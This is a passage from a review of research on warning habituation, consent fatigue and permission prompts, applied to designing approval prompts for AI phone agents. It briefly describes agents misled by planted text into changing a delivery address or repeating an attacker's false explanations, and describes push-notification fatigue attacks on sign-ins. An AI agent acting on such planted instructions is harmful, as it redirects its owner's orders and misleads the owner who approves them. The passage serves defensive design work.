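Several features of the experiment probably made the students more careful than ordinary phone users. They knew which four requests to look for, had passed a quiz, and stood to lose course credit. More than a third of their warnings contained a risky request, whereas an agent's owner may approve hundreds of prompts without meeting a harmful one. If harmful prompts were that rare, the low-prevalence effect would make people miss more of them. But the students were doing an assigned chore with apps they hadn't chosen, and a person who is about to spend their own money may check more carefully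 and for longer.

### New text in a familiar box

To refuse a risky app, a student in the fixed group had to notice that a familiar-looking box contained a different list. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested that step more directly in *Your Attention Please* (2013). They recruited people online, showed them the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and then changed what it said. Only 14% immediately recognised the change, according to Vance and colleagues. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compared four rates of exposure and found that the share of people who immediately recognised a change fell to about a third when the dialog appeared more often.

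Similarly, the only sign of trouble in an agent's approval prompt may be an unfamiliar street name in the middle of a sentence. The 14% figure probably overstates the danger, because the repetitions came much faster than an agent's prompts would and someone who misses a change at first may still catch it a moment later. But it's a reason not to judge a prompt by how clear it looks the first time. A designer could show the delivery address in large type only when it differs from the usual one, so that the prompt looks different when the address changes.

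### Habituation from notifications to warnings

The 40,191 Android users in a 2014 study received an average of about 26 notifications a day. If habituation generalizes, each notification could weaken their response to a security warning they have never seen.

In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this with 600 people online. The participants sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. They had ten seconds for each picture and lost a little of their bonus for every mistake. After each picture, a notification reported their score, and they had to click "Continue". The notification looked like the box Firefox shows when it asks for permission to use a person's location.

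At some point a security message appeared instead. Half the participants saw it after their first picture, before they had seen any notifications, and the other half saw it after 14 notifications. The researchers used four messages. Two looked much like the notification, and asked for the user's location or asked to install a browser extension. The other two looked quite different. One asked whether to save a program, and the other asked whether to open a spreadsheet containing macros, which are small programs that can carry malware. The participants believed that real websites had triggered the messages.

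Converting the reported odds into percentages gives the share of people who clicked through:

| Security message | Looks like the notification? | Shown first | Shown after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location request | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Extension request | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program | No | 3% | 3% |

Only the look-alike messages fared much worse after the notifications. People also answered the look-alikes faster, by about 1.1 seconds for the location request and 0.7 seconds for the extension request.

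To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck in place of a security message. People responded to the duck no faster after 14 notifications than at the start, which suggests they weren't simply tired or rushing through everything.

The evidence that habituation spreads is fairly good for the location request but weaker for the extension request, where the result is significant only in a one-sided test. The claim that it spreads only to similar-looking messages has even weaker support. The four messages differed in content as well as appearance, and so few people agreed to save the program in either position that a change would have been hard to detect. The researchers treat the save message as unaffected, but by their own figures people answered it about half a second faster after the notifications, a statistically significant difference (*p*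 = 0.021). A stronger test would show the same request in two different designs.

Vance and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may also have become more absorbed in the game as it went on, or learned where to click. And the participants saw 14 notifications within about five minutes, while a phone owner sees a similar number over half a day.

In a longer paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) report two field experiments and one fMRI experiment. They again conclude that habituation to everyday notifications spreads to security warnings, and they argue that this can happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. If so, teaching users what an agent's prompt looks like wouldn't be enough. Changing how the warnings look or how people respond to them reduced the problem. For example, if ordinary notifications need only a tap, an agent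 could ask its owner to slide a control across the screen to approve a payment.

That advice conflicts with the basic design principle that software should look and behave consistently. Apple and Microsoft both publish guidelines and tools to help developers follow this principle, because people find a familiar interface easier to use. A phone maker could keep most of that benefit by reserving one unusual design for the few agent actions that are costly or hard to undo. If the design appeared with every grocery order, people would habituate to it too.

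### Warnings in the middle of a task

People also disregard warnings because they're busy, which can happen the first time they see one. Unlike in inattentional blindness, they see the warning and respond to it, but badly. Psychologists call the underlying problem dual-task interference, in which doing two tasks at once makes people perform worse, even when both tasks are simple. The two main explanations are that people divide a limited mental capacity between the tasks, or that both tasks need the same mental process, which can serve only one at a time.

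In *More Harm Than Good?* (2016), Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while a permission warning interrupted a task that required them to keep information in mind. To answer the warning correctly, people had to recall security training, which depends on the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in remembering facts. Activity there was much lower when the warning interrupted the memory task than when people had only the warning to deal with. The larger the reduction, the more likely people were to disregard the warning. When the warning came immediately after the memory task, activity was about the same as when the warning was the only task.

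The researchers then tested a browser warning in an online experiment. When it appeared, 79% of people watching a video and 87% of those transferring a confirmation code disregarded it, according to *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, an article from BYU's Marriott School of Business. People paid more attention when the warning appeared after the video or while they were waiting for a page to load.

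Because an agent waits for an answer to its approval prompt, the phone could delay the prompt until the owner finishes watching a video or writing a message. The delay would annoy someone who asked for a car at the end of dinner, but a few minutes hardly matter for a grocery order due the next day.

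## How often people click through browser warnings

When a browser blocks a page with a warning, the user has to choose whether to continue or turn back, and software can record the choice. Researchers began measuring these choices in laboratories in the mid-2000s, with mostly discouraging results. Later records from ordinary browsing were more encouraging, although the share of people who turned back varied greatly between warnings.

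### Paper clips and fake emails

In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) tested whether browser warnings protect people from phishing, in which fake messages and websites trick them into handing over passwords. The researchers told 60 people in Pittsburgh that the study was about online shopping. Each person bought a box of paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from an eBay shop, using their own credit card and email account. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a fake email in the shop's name, with a link to an imitation login page. The Amazon email, for example, threatened to cancel the order unless the recipient clicked the link.

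The warning people saw next depended mainly on the browser they already used. Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 both blocked the page with a warning that advised the user to leave. Some Internet Explorer users instead saw a milder message that gave no advice and could only be dismissed. A control group saw no warning.

| Warning | People | Followed a link | Entered their details |
|---|---|---|---|
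| Firefox, interruptive | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interruptive | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive message worked no better than showing nothing. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user had started typing by then, the next keystroke closed it. Six of the ten people missed it at least once because they were looking at the keyboard or the box they were typing in. Gemini's notification chip is fainter than that message, but it stays on the screen while the agent works.

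The groups were small, and the researchers didn't assign people to browsers at random. Even if 17% of all Firefox users would have entered their details, a group of 20 could plausibly have included none of them. But the difference between the two interruptive warnings is too large to attribute to chance, and it needs explaining because both warnings blocked the page.

Familiarity probably explains part of the difference between the two groups. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Many of the Internet Explorer users had probably seen a different warning, because the browser showed a similar page for expired certificates, which are often harmless. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those." People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it through and more likely to ignore it.

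This is what we would expect to see outside a brain scanner if habituation generalizes. However, nearly everyone who ignored a warning also said they didn't trust it, which may be a fair conclusion after years of false alarms. One participant reasoned that the danger couldn't be serious because the browser still let them continue. A phone's owner could likewise assume that an agent's prompt wouldn't include an "Approve" button for something dangerous.

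### Certificate warnings in the laboratory

Certificate warnings did worse in early experiments, several of which Akhawe and Felt review. In 2006, Dhamija and colleagues showed 22 people a set of websites and asked them to pick out the fraudulent ones. Even with that task in mind, 15 of them quickly clicked through a certificate warning when it appeared, and only one person could later describe its message.

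Sunshine and colleagues (2009) described browser warnings to 409 people in an online survey, and fewer than half said they would continue to the site. The researchers then had 100 people look up information online in a laboratory. On a bank's website, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through the warning. On a university library's website, 95% of Firefox 2 users and 100% of Internet Explorer 7 users did. People in the laboratory were much less cautious than survey respondents said they would be, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask phone owners whether they would check an agent's work.

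Firefox 3, which replaced a simple dialog box with a full-page warning, had lower click-through rates of 55% for the bank and 60% for the library. So even the discouraging studies suggest that design mattered. Among the worse results, 81% of Krol and colleagues' participants ignored a download warning in 2012.

A laboratory can make people careless, though. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative group and found click-through rates of 80% for Firefox 3.5 and 72% for Internet Explorer 7 on the bank's site. Afterwards, 46% of the participants said they clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Schechter and colleagues (2007) found direct evidence of this. Of their 57 participants, 53% continued past a warning on a bank's site, but only 36% of those using their own passwords instead of playing a role did so.

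The same doubt hangs over Anthropic's experiment, in which few of the paid testers refused a dangerous command.

### Twenty-five million warnings

Akhawe and Felt studied warnings outside the laboratory using telemetry, the usage data that browsers send to their makers with users' permission. They counted 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome, mostly in May and June 2013. The users were doing their own browsing, not a task set by researchers, and were risking their own passwords and computers.

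| Warning | Click-through rate, Firefox | Click-through rate, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people turned back at each kind of warning except Chrome's certificate warning. Between 77% and 93% turned back at malware and phishing warnings. Nearly all of those warnings were correct, so these figures are close to the rate at which people avoided real threats. No other browser figures are as encouraging for phone agents. But in these cases, software had already found the danger, and the warning told people to leave.

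In the same records, Chrome users on Android clicked through 64.6% of certificate warnings, compared with 71.1% on Windows. Small screens therefore don't seem to make people more careless, although phone users may have been visiting different sites.

The closest comparison between laboratory and field is Firefox's certificate warning. People clicked through it 55% to 80% of the time in the two laboratory studies and 33% of the time in ordinary use. Firefox changed the wording between the laboratory and field measurements, so the laboratory setting may account for only part of the difference. For phishing, the laboratory rate was lower than the field rate. None of the 20 Firefox users in the shopping study fell for the phishing, while the field click-through rate was 9.1%. These results are consistent, because at a rate of 9.1% about one in seven groups of 20 would contain nobody who clicked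 through.

The field figures have weaknesses too. Only about 1% of Firefox users had agreed to share their data, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that these users are more likely than others to click through warnings. Firefox's certificate rate comes from 10,976 warnings, all seen by people testing pre-release versions, compared with 16.7 million warnings for Chrome.

Some groups were much less cautious than average. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Users of Chrome's most experimental version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, more than twice the usual rate. The researchers suggest that technical skill makes people more willing to take the risk, but they didn't measure skill directly, and the pattern didn't hold for every warning. If they are right, early users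 of phone agents may be less careful than later ones.

### Why Chrome and Firefox differed

Chrome users were about twice as likely as Firefox users to click through a certificate warning. Chrome required one click to continue and Firefox required three, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that this explains the difference. Chrome required one more click than Firefox for malware and phishing warnings, yet Chrome users still continued more often. About 85% of the people who reached the last step of Firefox's certificate warning went through with it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning, and that additional clicks then have little effect.

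A comparison between two browsers can't settle this, because they differ in many other ways. But it raises a question about making an agent's owner slide a control to approve a payment. If the slider helps, it may be because it interrupts a habit of tapping, in which case a second "Are you sure?" box might achieve very little.

Part of the gap comes from how the two browsers stored decisions. Once a Firefox user had accepted a site's faulty certificate, Firefox by default didn't show the warning for it again, while Chrome showed it on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. That person's click-through rate is 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, for the same choices. Approval rates for phone agents will have the same problem, because an owner who picks "Always allow" for a grocery app approves once,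 while one who picks "Ask every time" may approve fifty times.

Another part of the 37-point gap arises because the figures leave out warnings that users couldn't click through. Chrome showed these on some important sites, including PayPal and Twitter, and they made up 20% of its certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. People would probably have been cautious on such sites, so leaving these warnings out makes Chrome's users look more reckless. This accounts for at most 15 points of the gap.

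Appearance probably also contributed. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. But the researchers don't think design was the main cause, because the two browsers' malware and phishing warnings also looked different, and the gaps in click-through rates for those were much smaller.

The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warnings ranged from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week, while Firefox's stayed within one percentage point of its average. If a well-known site accidentally loaded an advertisement from a dangerous source, Chrome blocked the whole page with a warning, while Firefox blocked just the advertisement, without a warning. Chrome users therefore saw warnings about sites they knew and trusted. These warnings could look like false alarms, and Akhawe and Felt believe that many users didn't take them seriously. People could react the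 same way to a phone agent that asks for approval whenever it opens a familiar app.

### Turning back without understanding

Google then tested new designs within Chrome, which avoided comparing users of two browsers. In one experiment, Chrome displayed six alternative certificate warnings a total of 130,754 times during everyday browsing. The warnings differed in their images, style and number of steps needed to continue. Google's redesigns in 2014 and 2015 got more people to turn back but didn't improve people's understanding of the warnings.

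In the shopping study, two people in the Internet Explorer group stayed safe without reading the warning. They closed the window as soon as it appeared, then went back to the email and clicked the link again, repeating this four or five times. They mistakenly concluded that the website was broken.

Other participants followed the advice but misunderstood the danger. Nearly a third of those who left the phishing sites thought their orders would be cancelled, so they still believed the email. Egelman and colleagues asked 25 people where the fake links had come from, and only three realised the sender had nothing to do with Amazon or eBay. In the Firefox group, 13 people read a warning all the way through, but 19 understood the choices it offered.

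A browser warning can steer people towards leaving because leaving is always the safe answer. If the designer makes it the easiest option, a person who reads nothing will probably leave. An agent's approval prompt has no answer that is always right. If it steers people towards refusing, they will refuse groceries they asked for, and if it steers them towards approving, they may approve an order sent to a stranger. Designers can use this technique only when software has already flagged a possible problem, which in effect makes the prompt a warning.

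Comprehension therefore matters more for ordinary prompts than it does in a browser, so the important detail should appear where people will see it. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". Chrome named the specific fault in the main text of its warning, and the click-through rate varied with the fault, from 57.4% for expired certificates to 81.8% for certificates from an issuer the browser didn't trust. Firefox named the fault only in its last dialog box, where it made little difference. Akhawe and Felt conclude that Chrome's users were taking in at least some of what they read.

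The comparison isn't quite fair, because anyone who reached Firefox's last dialog box had already decided to continue. Still, hiding a delivery address behind a "View details" link would be unwise.

People can still misjudge a detail after seeing it. In the shopping study, the warning led 11 Firefox users to look for other signs of fraud, such as an odd web address, and all of them stayed safe. Four Internet Explorer users also checked, but wrongly concluded from what they saw that the site was real. One participant thought that an address containing "amazonaccounts" was genuine. An agent's owner should find a delivery address easier to check, since most people know their own address. But they could misjudge an unfamiliar seller's name, just as that participant misjudged the web address.

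### What a count of clicks leaves out

Telemetry records enormous numbers of real choices, but it can't show which of them were mistakes. Certificate warnings are the hardest case, because Akhawe and Felt had no way to tell false alarms from real attacks. At Chrome's rate, users click through 702,000 of every million certificate warnings. If 1,000 of those million warnings were about real attacks, the total could be the same whether users turned back from all 1,000 or clicked through every one.

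How quickly people decided hints at how much thought they gave the warning. Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Those who left took longer, with 47% deciding within 3.5 seconds. People also clicked through the most common type of error fastest, which Akhawe and Felt read as a sign of warning fatigue. But Chrome repeated the warning on every visit, so some of the fast clicks must have come from people returning to a site they had already decided to trust. The records didn't include which site a person was visiting, so the two explanations can't be separated.

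Other records show that some users were still thinking as they clicked through. When Firefox users reached the last dialog box, they unticked the option to remember their decision in 21.3% of cases, perhaps because they were willing to take the risk once but not permanently. In 14.6% of cases, they backed out at that point.

Researchers have to ask people why they chose as they did, preferably straight away. Participants in the shopping study gave their reasons in a survey at the end, when some may have forgotten them or made up better ones. Akhawe and Felt recommended experience sampling, in which a short survey appears right after a person has answered a real warning. Reeder, Felt and colleagues used this method in the field in *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*. One drawback is that people who realise a study is about security may become more careful,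 so Akhawe and Felt suggested hiding the purpose among questions on other subjects. A similar survey on phones could ask people what they had just approved, which would show whether they had read the prompt.

### Chrome's limit on warnings

In October 2026, Google Chrome began interrupting all users with a warning before connecting to a public website over HTTP, the older, unencrypted form of web connection. An attacker on the network can read or change data sent over HTTP. HTTPS prevents this by encrypting the connection.

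Chrome already marked insecure HTTP pages "Not Secure" in the address bar, but Google no longer thought that was enough. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. People can overlook the label, and it never appears when an insecure page instantly redirects to a secure one. Most importantly, it appears after the connection, when the harm may already have happened. Gemini's chip doesn't warn the owner in advance either.

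*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) set out Chrome's plan to warn people before opening pages without HTTPS, a year before the change. In 2015, such warnings would have been too frequent to tolerate, because only 30% to 45% of the pages people opened in Chrome used HTTPS. By around 2020, the share had reached 95% to 99% and then more or less levelled off, leaving about one page in fifty without HTTPS.

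Google reduced the number further in three ways. It made Chrome remember which insecure sites a person had accepted, so regular visitors don't see the warning again. It exempted private addresses, such as the one used to set up a home router, because an attacker would have to be on the same local network. This mattered most on Linux, where HTTPS accounts for 84% of page visits when private sites are included and nearly 97% when they are excluded. It also asked the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic to switch to HTTPS.

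Google then tried the setting on a small percentage of users. The median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% saw fewer than three. The numbers were lower still after the full launch. Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026) quotes figures showing that nearly 95% of desktop users see no HTTP warnings in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Warnings are less frequent on phones. Once a user has accepted a site, Chrome warns about it again only if they have stayed away for at least two weeks.

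These figures measure how often people see the warning, not how they respond to it. People have little chance to habituate to a rare warning, but most of its appearances can still be false alarms. Scripting News' *Wednesday, December 2, 2026* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chrome now warns readers about a harmless post from 2000. It grants that Google's wording is "strictly true" but says it deceives readers about the danger. Google is right that someone on the network could tamper with the page on its way to the reader. But a person who sees the warning only on old blog posts, and never comes to harm, has good reason to stop reading it.

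Phone agents could prompt people far more often than Chrome warns them. 9to5Google reported that free accounts get five Gemini requests a day, so someone who used them all and answered one prompt for each would see 35 prompts a week. An agent's maker could copy some of Google's methods, such as not asking about low-risk actions and letting old permissions expire. Remembering past approvals is harder to copy. A browser can remember a site because the risk, an unencrypted connection, is much the same on every visit. But if the owner approves a grocery app on Monday, the agent may be about to send Tuesday's order to a different address.

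## Consent requests: app permissions, cookie banners and sign-in approvals

Consent requests usually come from companies that hope people will agree, whereas browser warnings usually advise people to turn back. People also see far more consent requests than warnings. An agent's approval prompt resembles a consent request in that the user has to say yes to get what they asked for.

Consent fatigue means agreeing to requests without considering them because there are too many. A tap on "Accept" isn't proof of fatigue, since it can have other explanations. The person may be indifferent, and would have agreed just as quickly to the first request they ever saw. The designer may have hidden the option to refuse. Or the person may have understood the request and agreed with it, as the law intends.

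Researchers can distinguish fatigue, indifference, steering by design and informed agreement by changing the requests and seeing whether people's answers change. Fewer requests should make fatigued people more careful but have no effect on indifferent ones. A visible "Reject" button should change the answers of people whom the design had steered. People who give informed agreement should answer differently when the request changes, such as when a torch app requests access to their contacts. Researchers have often varied the design of consent requests but rarely their number, so there is less direct evidence of fatigue than the popularity of the term suggests. The three-week app-install experiment, in which refusals fell as warnings accumulated, comes closer to testing for fatigue than most studies.

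### Permissions before installation

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, where the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) asked 308 Android users what they had looked at before their last installation, and 17.5% mentioned permissions.

People tend to overstate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also met 25 users in a coffee shop and watched them install a coupon app on their own phones. They left out one person who had never installed an app unaided. Of the other 24, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about them but didn't look, and ten didn't know that the page listed any.

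Three of the ten who knew about the list said they had stopped reading it. Another participant no longer worried about location access because so many apps requested it. These people may have had consent fatigue, since about 90% of apps showed permission warnings at the time. But fatigue doesn't explain well why ten others had never noticed the list.

Reading the list didn't guarantee understanding it. In the survey, 302 people each answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow, and only eight got all three right. The marking was strict. An answer counted only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option. But the coffee-shop participants did poorly on an easier question. Only nine of the 25 could say whether a particular app on their own phone could send text messages, which is no better than guessing.

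Large headings caused many of the errors. Android put the permission to read a phone's status and identity under "Phone calls", and several people concluded that the app could listen to their calls. An agent's prompt could instead lead people to underestimate a request if a reassuring heading such as "Update your order" appeared above a new delivery address.

Five of the 25 participants had paid attention to permissions at some point and understood them reasonably well. Only two of those five had ever cancelled an installation because of permissions. The sample is tiny, but it shows how quickly the number of people protected falls when they must notice, understand and act on permissions.

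### Permissions during use

Android has since moved sensitive requests to the moment when an app first needs the data, when the user is more likely to see what they are for. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) explored what would happen if phones asked every time. They gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded 27 million permission checks. Apps obtained sensitive data, mostly locations and text messages, an average of 5,111 times per person per day, or about once every 17 seconds, which is too often for anyone to answer a prompt each time.

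If an app asks only once, though, people may not anticipate every later use of the permission. Someone who lets a map use their location while driving may not expect it to do so overnight, and three-quarters of the checks happened when the user had no sign that the app was running. At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a sensitive request. They said they would have blocked 35% of 423 such requests, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one.

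Refusing a request in a survey has no consequences, but *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded real decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, who used their own phones for 30 days. They refused 16.7% of 36,152 requests. That figure includes changes people made in the phone's settings, which were about 8% of the decisions and ended in refusal 40% of the time. Without those changes, people refused roughly 15% of the prompts.

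The 85% approval rate is weak evidence of consent fatigue, because these participants made only 21 decisions each in a month, fewer than one a day. They also distinguished between requests, refusing microphone access 30% of the time and storage access 12% of the time, which they couldn't have done by tapping "Allow" without looking. Asked for their reasons straight afterwards, they mostly said that they wanted a feature that needed the permission, that the app wouldn't work otherwise, or that they trusted the developer. Fewer said they just wanted the screen to go away, though some may have been reluctant to admit it.

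The participants had responded to online advertisements and agreed to install an app that monitored their phone use, so they may have been less protective of their data than most people. The results exclude another 2,207 people who joined but left before the 30 days were up.

#### Expected requests

Cao and colleagues found that people refused 12.2% of the requests they had expected and 26.9% of those they hadn't, which suggests they notice when something is out of place. This gap may overstate the effect, because participants reported these expectations after deciding, and a person who has just refused a request may be more inclined to call it unexpected. When participants stated their expectations at installation, before seeing any prompt, the gap was much smaller, with 10.2% of expected requests refused and 14.2% of unexpected ones. They knew less about the app at that point, so the true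 effect may lie somewhere between the two.

Even by the larger estimate, people granted nearly three-quarters of the requests that surprised them. Some of those approvals were surely reasonable. But an attacker who wants to change a delivery address has an advantage if the request arrives during a grocery order, when the owner expects a question about delivery.

Interviews with 19 American Android users by Bugiel and co-authors suggest that people form expectations about an app before any permission prompt appears. How they discover the app, what type of app it is and how much they trust other people's recommendations all influence their permission choices in advance. A user who trusts the maker of a phone agent may therefore be inclined to approve the first request before reading it.

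#### Explained requests

Some apps explain why they need a permission before the system prompt appears. Cao and colleagues report that people refused 7.1% of requests with an explanation and 15.4% of those without one. Explanations were also associated with fewer refusals in a statistical model that accounted for differences between people, apps and permissions.

The comparison may be misleading, though. Many explanations come with a "Not now" button, and if the user presses it, the app never shows the system prompt. The main count leaves out these refusals, but the researchers found 540 of them among the English-language messages. If 7.1% of the 1,804 explained requests were refused, or about 128, adding the 540 makes 668 refusals out of 2,344, or 28%. This estimate is rough, since one person may have pressed "Not now" several times for the same app. But it is enough to doubt that explanations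 halve refusals, and they might even increase them.

A higher approval rate for an agent's requests wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. An explanation helps only if it is true, and Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were wrong. An agent misled by planted text may repeat the attacker's false claims in its explanation.

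Showing permission prompts while an app is in use has not solved the comprehension problem either. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* surveyed 1,559 people and found several common misunderstandings about what the prompts allow.

### Cookie banners

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to track what the person does online. European law requires consent for cookies that a site doesn't strictly need, and consent notices spread quickly after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018.

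Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. When they first varied the position, 37.1% of visitors responded to a box in the bottom left corner, 9.6% to a bar along the bottom and 2.9% to a bar along the top. The researchers suggest that the box did best because it covered the text people had come to read. Gemini's notification chip sits at the top of the screen, where it covers very little.

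They then showed some visitors a list of cookie categories with every box already ticked, and others the same list with the optional boxes empty. Utz and colleagues compared the results with three million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices to other websites. The table covers only people who accepted or declined all the optional categories, and shows the share who accepted them.

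| Optional boxes | German shopping site | Cookiebot's clients |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked in advance | 83.55% | 98.84% |
| Empty | 0.16% | 5.59% |

Most people evidently submitted whatever the website had already selected, so the two rows don't show whether people want tracking or object to it. They could have done so out of fatigue or indifference, but the difference between the rows is due to the design. An agent that preselects "Always allow" would probably collect a great many permanent permissions in the same way.

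In a follow-up survey that allowed more than one answer, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on the notice said they did so because it annoyed them, 16 because they thought the site wouldn't work otherwise, and 13 out of habit. Only 110 people answered the survey, so it shows some visitors' reasons but gives little evidence of how common each one was.

#### The missing reject button

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, better isolated the effect of design by showing all eight designs to the same people. Forty adults in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent notices to the websites they visited. Each person saw 32 notices, with instructions to answer according to their own preferences.

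Taking "Reject all" off the first page of the notice raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though people could still refuse by opening another page. The participants' views on privacy presumably didn't change from one notice to the next, so neither indifference nor informed agreement can explain the increase. Fatigue may have contributed, because someone who is tired of notices is less likely to look for a hidden button.

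Listing the purposes of the tracking, or the companies involved, on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 percentage points. But people chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 cases, and 93% of interactions never went beyond the first page, so the details seem to have put people off consenting rather than helped them choose what to allow.

The researchers also compared a banner, which leaves the website usable, with a barrier, which blocks it until the user answers. People ignored the banner more than three times as often, but those who answered consented at about the same rate in both cases.

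The sample of 40 people, mostly students, was small, and few of them had long experience with European cookie notices. Such experience might have made them more careless, or quicker to find the option to refuse.

Dark patterns, designs that steer people towards an answer they might not otherwise give, were common in consent notices. Soe, Nordberg and colleagues (2020), in *Circumvention by design*, inspected the notices on 300 news sites and found dark patterns on 297, according to the review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023). Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 popular British sites and found that only 11.8% met three basic legal conditions: an explicit act of consent, refusal as easy as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes.

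When these sites listed their tracking companies, they named a median of 315, and the descriptions took about 32 minutes to read on average. Under Herley's rule, reading them would not be worth the time for a visitor who wants to read one news article.

#### The European Commission's proposals

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Websites would have to let people refuse with a single click. After a refusal, a site couldn't ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. Browsers would eventually be able to send a person's choice to websites automatically, and the sites would have to respect it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on a text before this becomes law.

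The six-month limit addresses fatigue, the single click addresses manipulative design, and the browser signal could help with both. Earlier signals failed because websites could ignore them, as Utz and colleagues note of the Do Not Track standard. The Commission's version would be binding, but it would exempt media companies, and Soe and colleagues found dark patterns in nearly every notice on news sites.

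A phone agent could adopt standing refusals. If its owner has once refused to share their contacts, the agent shouldn't ask again with every new task.

### Sign-in approvals

Cookie banners repeat because every website has its own, but sign-in approvals can also repeat because an attacker is triggering them. Many companies protect accounts with a second step after the password, in which the owner taps "Approve" or "Deny" on a phone notification. Someone who has stolen the password can send that notification again and again.

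According to Uber, an attacker who had probably bought a contractor's password kept trying to log in to the company's systems in September 2022. The contractor didn't approve the first sign-in requests but eventually accepted one. Press reports said the attacker had also messaged the contractor while posing as technical support. If so, deception may have mattered as much as fatigue from the repeated requests.

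Microsoft said that year that about 1% of users approve such a request the first time they get one. That sounds reassuring until the requests multiply. If the chance of approval is *p* each time, the chance of at least one approval in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and 50 requests, the chance of at least one approval is 39%. The formula assumes that each answer is independent of the last, which is unlikely. Some people would become suspicious and refuse every time, while others would give in to stop the buzzing. But the formula shows why a system that accepts a yes after any number of refusals is weak even when most people answer correctly. An agent shouldn't be able to repeat a request that its owner has just refused.

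With number matching, the owner approves a login by typing a short number from the login screen into the phone. An owner who didn't start the login can't see the number, so tapping by reflex no longer lets anyone in. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended the method in October 2022 for organisations that couldn't yet adopt stronger protection, and Microsoft began requiring it for notifications from its sign-in app in May 2023.

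The method asks for a number that an honest user has and an attacker's victim normally lacks, so it doesn't depend on the owner becoming more attentive or better at judging requests. It can still fail if the attacker phones the victim and reads the number out, or shows it on a fake login page.

An agent's approval prompt might achieve the same effect if it asked "What is the house number for this delivery?" before showing the address. The phone could then compare the answer with what the agent was about to enter. If the prompt instead displayed the new address and asked the owner to copy the house number, the owner could copy a stranger's number without thinking. Answering the question for every grocery order would be tedious, but it might be reasonable when the address has changed.

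### Apple's tracking prompt

People do not agree to every request that stands in their way. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before tracking a person across other companies' apps and websites, and published estimates generally show more people refusing than agreeing. Apple's prompt offers two main choices, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". Most of the estimates come from advertising and analytics companies, and they vary because some include people who have set their phone to refuse every such request automatically.

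The question in Apple's tracking prompt is short, the two buttons are equally easy to press, and Apple doesn't let apps withhold features from people who refuse. People who refuse an app access to the camera, by contrast, may lose the feature they wanted.

The refusals show that repeated requests don't inevitably wear people down into saying yes. They don't prove that people think about the question, because someone who always taps "Ask App Not to Track" may also be acting on reflex. When people lose nothing by refusing, they may come to refuse out of habit.

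An agent's owner is rarely in that position. Refusing a grocery order means going without groceries or starting again. An agent could make refusal easier by letting its owner reject the new address and keep the rest of the order.

### Requests that don't fit the task

People also seem to judge a request by whether it fits what they are doing. In Wijesekera and colleagues' study, participants wanted to block 149 requests and considered 53% of them irrelevant to the app's purpose. They would have allowed another 274 and thought 71% of those were necessary for it. One participant couldn't see why an alarm clock needed their location.

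People can make this kind of judgment without technical knowledge, and it suggests when an agent should ask. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes software that learns which uses of data a person accepts and in what circumstances. The software would ask again only when the circumstances change. An agent built this way might buy the usual milk and eggs without a prompt but ask before sending them to a new address.

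However, the software would have to recognise the change. If an attacker managed to disguise a new address as a correction to the old one, the owner would see either no prompt or one that seemed to fit the task.

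## Whether people notice camera, microphone and other status indicators

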